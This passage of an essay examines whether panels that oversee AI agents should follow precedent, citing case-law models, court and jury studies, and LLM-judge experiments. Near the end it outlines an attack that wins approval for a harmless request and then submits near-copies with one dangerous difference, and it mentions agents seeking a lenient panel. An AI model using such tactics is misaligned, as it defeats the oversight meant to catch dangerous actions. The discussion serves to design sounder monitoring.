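|---|---|---|---|
| Decided case | No restore test, data in use | Past retention period, disk nearly full | Refused |
| Only remaining copy | No restore test, data in use, no other copy | Past retention period | Must refuse |
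| Copy stored elsewhere | No restore test, data in use | Past retention period, disk nearly full, second copy elsewhere | Open |
| Archived data | No restore test | Past retention period | Open |

The *reason model* also uses the panel's written reasons. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) represents a precedent as a case, an outcome and a reason, which is a set of factors that favour the outcome. If the panel had written that the missing restore test was reason enough to refuse, it would have decided that this one factor outweighs both factors for approval. It would then also have to refuse the request about archived data, even though nobody is using that data. A panel that votes only on verdicts has no joint reason to record, so its precedents cover fewer cases.

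Neither model helps if members disagree about the factors. Fox and colleagues found that AI judges often overlook omissions, so a monitor might not detect that nobody had run a restore test and would then miss the precedent.

Precedents can also conflict. In an example from *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), a court decides for the defendant although an earlier plaintiff had won with a weaker case. A third case then has to go to the plaintiff under one precedent and to the defendant under the other. An oversight panel could create such a conflict if its evening members overlooked a daytime verdict. Software that compares the factors in each case can detect the conflict before the panel issues the later verdict, but somebody must have authority to decide which precedent stands. *When Precedents Clash* models this authority by marking when a court may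 overrule its own earlier decision.

### Small panels and review by the full membership

In the US federal appeals courts, most cases are heard by three judges from a larger bench, and the panel's membership changes from case to case. Later panels generally have to follow an earlier panel's published decision, but the full court can overrule it by hearing a case *en banc*, with all or many of its judges sitting together. Meta's Oversight Board also assigns cases to small panels. The whole board reviews their draft decisions, and under its charter, earlier decisions are highly persuasive in similar cases.

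Full review matters because a small panel can set a precedent that most of the pool would reject. Suppose ten members of a 15-member pool would refuse a certain kind of request and five would approve it. A randomly chosen panel of three has a 24% chance of approving. If earlier verdicts don't bind them, two separately chosen panels disagree 37% of the time. If the first verdict binds every later panel, they never disagree, but there is a 24% chance that they must all approve.

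Over many kinds of request, the expected share of verdicts that go against the pool's majority is 24% whether or not precedent is binding. With binding precedent, though, those verdicts come in long runs rather than being scattered. This makes a bad precedent more harmful, but it also makes it worthwhile for all 15 members to review a precedent once, because one correction fixes every later case. If most of the pool makes the same mistake, a full review will only confirm it.

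Court data show how inconsistent judges can be, although the available measurements cover single judges and juries more than appeal panels. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compared similar bail cases that came before different judges. Two judges made the same decision only about 50% to 60% of the time, and coin tosses would agree about 50% of the time. The cases were not identical, so differences between them may explain some of the disagreement. *The Judge Variable* (2025) calls the influence of a judge's identity on outcomes significantly underexplored.

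Earlier verdicts can influence a group even if no rule makes them binding. *Path Dependency in Jury Decision Making* examined more than 27,000 verdicts from over 900 juries at London's Old Bailey in the 18th and 19th centuries. After a jury found one defendant guilty, the chance that it would convict the next rose by between 6.7% and 14.1%. Most of the effect came from the most recent verdict and from pairs of similar cases. An oversight panel that judges a batch of requests in one sitting may have the same problem. Giving the members the requests in different orders would help the operator detect it.

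### What AI judges do with past decisions

Some experiments have given AI judges past decisions to follow. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions. Rapoport and a co-author note in a commentary that the model followed precedent more closely than the human judges did.

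Past decisions can also improve accuracy. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) asked people and language models to moderate Reddit comments and rate the toxicity of social media posts, using either written guidelines or past cases. When judges used past cases, software found the 15 most similar ones, the judge marked which applied, and the verdict followed from those. Accuracy was higher with past cases than with guidelines in four of the five groups studied, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 points for models.

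In those four groups, the human judges improved only when the cases they had marked determined the verdict. When they looked at the same cases but chose the verdict freely, they did no better than with the guidelines. In the fifth group, a Reddit community that tolerates a lot of ambiguity, judges did better when they chose freely. Chen and Zhang measured accuracy against each group's own recorded judgements, so their results show that past cases help a judge match a group's existing standard, not that the standard is good. The study also didn't test whether different judges agreed more often.

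In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how a past case's recorded verdict and its facts each affect a model's decision. They wrote requests under nine public policies, such as refund rules, and selected 65 that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. The model then judged each request alongside three near-copies that served as past cases. The near-copies' facts called for approval under the policy in some runs and for denial in others. The researchers labelled the near-copies as approved, labelled them as denied or left out the verdicts. Without any past cases, the model approved 55% of the requests.

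| Recorded verdict on the past cases | Facts call for approval | Facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44% | 74% |
| None shown | 33% | 59% |
| Denied | 6% | 29% |

Changing the recorded verdicts from "denied" to "approved" raised the approval rate by about 42 percentage points on average. Changing the facts of the earlier requests so that they clearly met the policy lowered it, perhaps because a borderline request looked weaker by comparison, although the experiment can't establish why. The effect of the facts was about the same size whether human annotators thought the request deserved approval or denial, so it wasn't simply correcting the model's mistakes.

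Even accurate precedents affected how often the model approved requests. It approved 55% without precedents, but only 44% or 29% with correctly labelled past cases, depending on which kind it was given. If the search software happens to return mostly refusals, the panel may become stricter.

Recorded verdicts had the most effect where they should. In another run, the effect was 43 points when the recorded verdicts were on near-copies of the request, but only 9 when they were on near-copies of a different request under the same policy. The effect was also small for requests that weren't close calls. But Yao and colleagues studied customer-service decisions by single models, so a panel's operator would need to repeat the test on dangerous actions and on the panel's combined verdict.

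### Whether precedent preserves mistakes

The main objection to precedent is that one mistaken verdict can spoil many later ones. Yao and colleagues' experiment supports this, because the model followed wrong labels as well as right ones. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the verdicts in a store of past cases, decisions shifted toward the errors by about 18 points. When they reversed the verdicts on cases that the search software was most likely to retrieve, the shift was about 40 points. In one system that *Agent-as-a-Judge* surveys, stored findings brought limited benefit and may have spread errors.

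An attacker could exploit the panel's reliance on earlier verdicts by getting a harmless request approved and then submitting near-copies with one dangerous difference. The result model offers some protection, because an earlier approval doesn't bind the panel if the new case has an extra factor against approval. A language model shown both cases doesn't apply this test unless its instructions or the surrounding software require it.

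Yao and colleagues had a model decide each stored case again, without seeing the recorded verdict, before using the case as a precedent. In an unplanned analysis, this cut the shifts of 18 and 40 points to at most 10. On their planned measure, it reduced the effect of wrong labels by an estimated 31% to 50%, short of their 70% goal. The checking model's mistakes also affected some decisions even when every stored verdict was correct. Rechecking therefore replaces some old mistakes with new ones. It also weakens precedent, because a new model's reading of the old case replaces the panel's verdict.

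Defenders of precedent can reply that abandoning it wouldn't remove the mistakes. In the pool of 15, the same share of verdicts goes against the majority either way, but without precedent those verdicts are scattered and harder to find. A written precedent lets reviewers examine a specific decision and the reason for it. This reply works only if somebody reviews precedents and has the authority to overturn them. The reply is weaker for irreversible actions, because correcting a precedent doesn't restore the files that earlier agents deleted under it.

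An oversight panel could treat refusals and approvals differently. A refusal would bind later panels until the evidence changed or the full membership overruled it, so an agent couldn't keep asking until it found a lenient panel. Later panels would consider an earlier approval but wouldn't have to follow it, so they could still refuse if they noticed a danger that the earlier panel had missed. Mistaken refusals would accumulate and make the panel gradually stricter, so the full membership would need to regularly review a sample of old refusals, including those that nobody had appealed.
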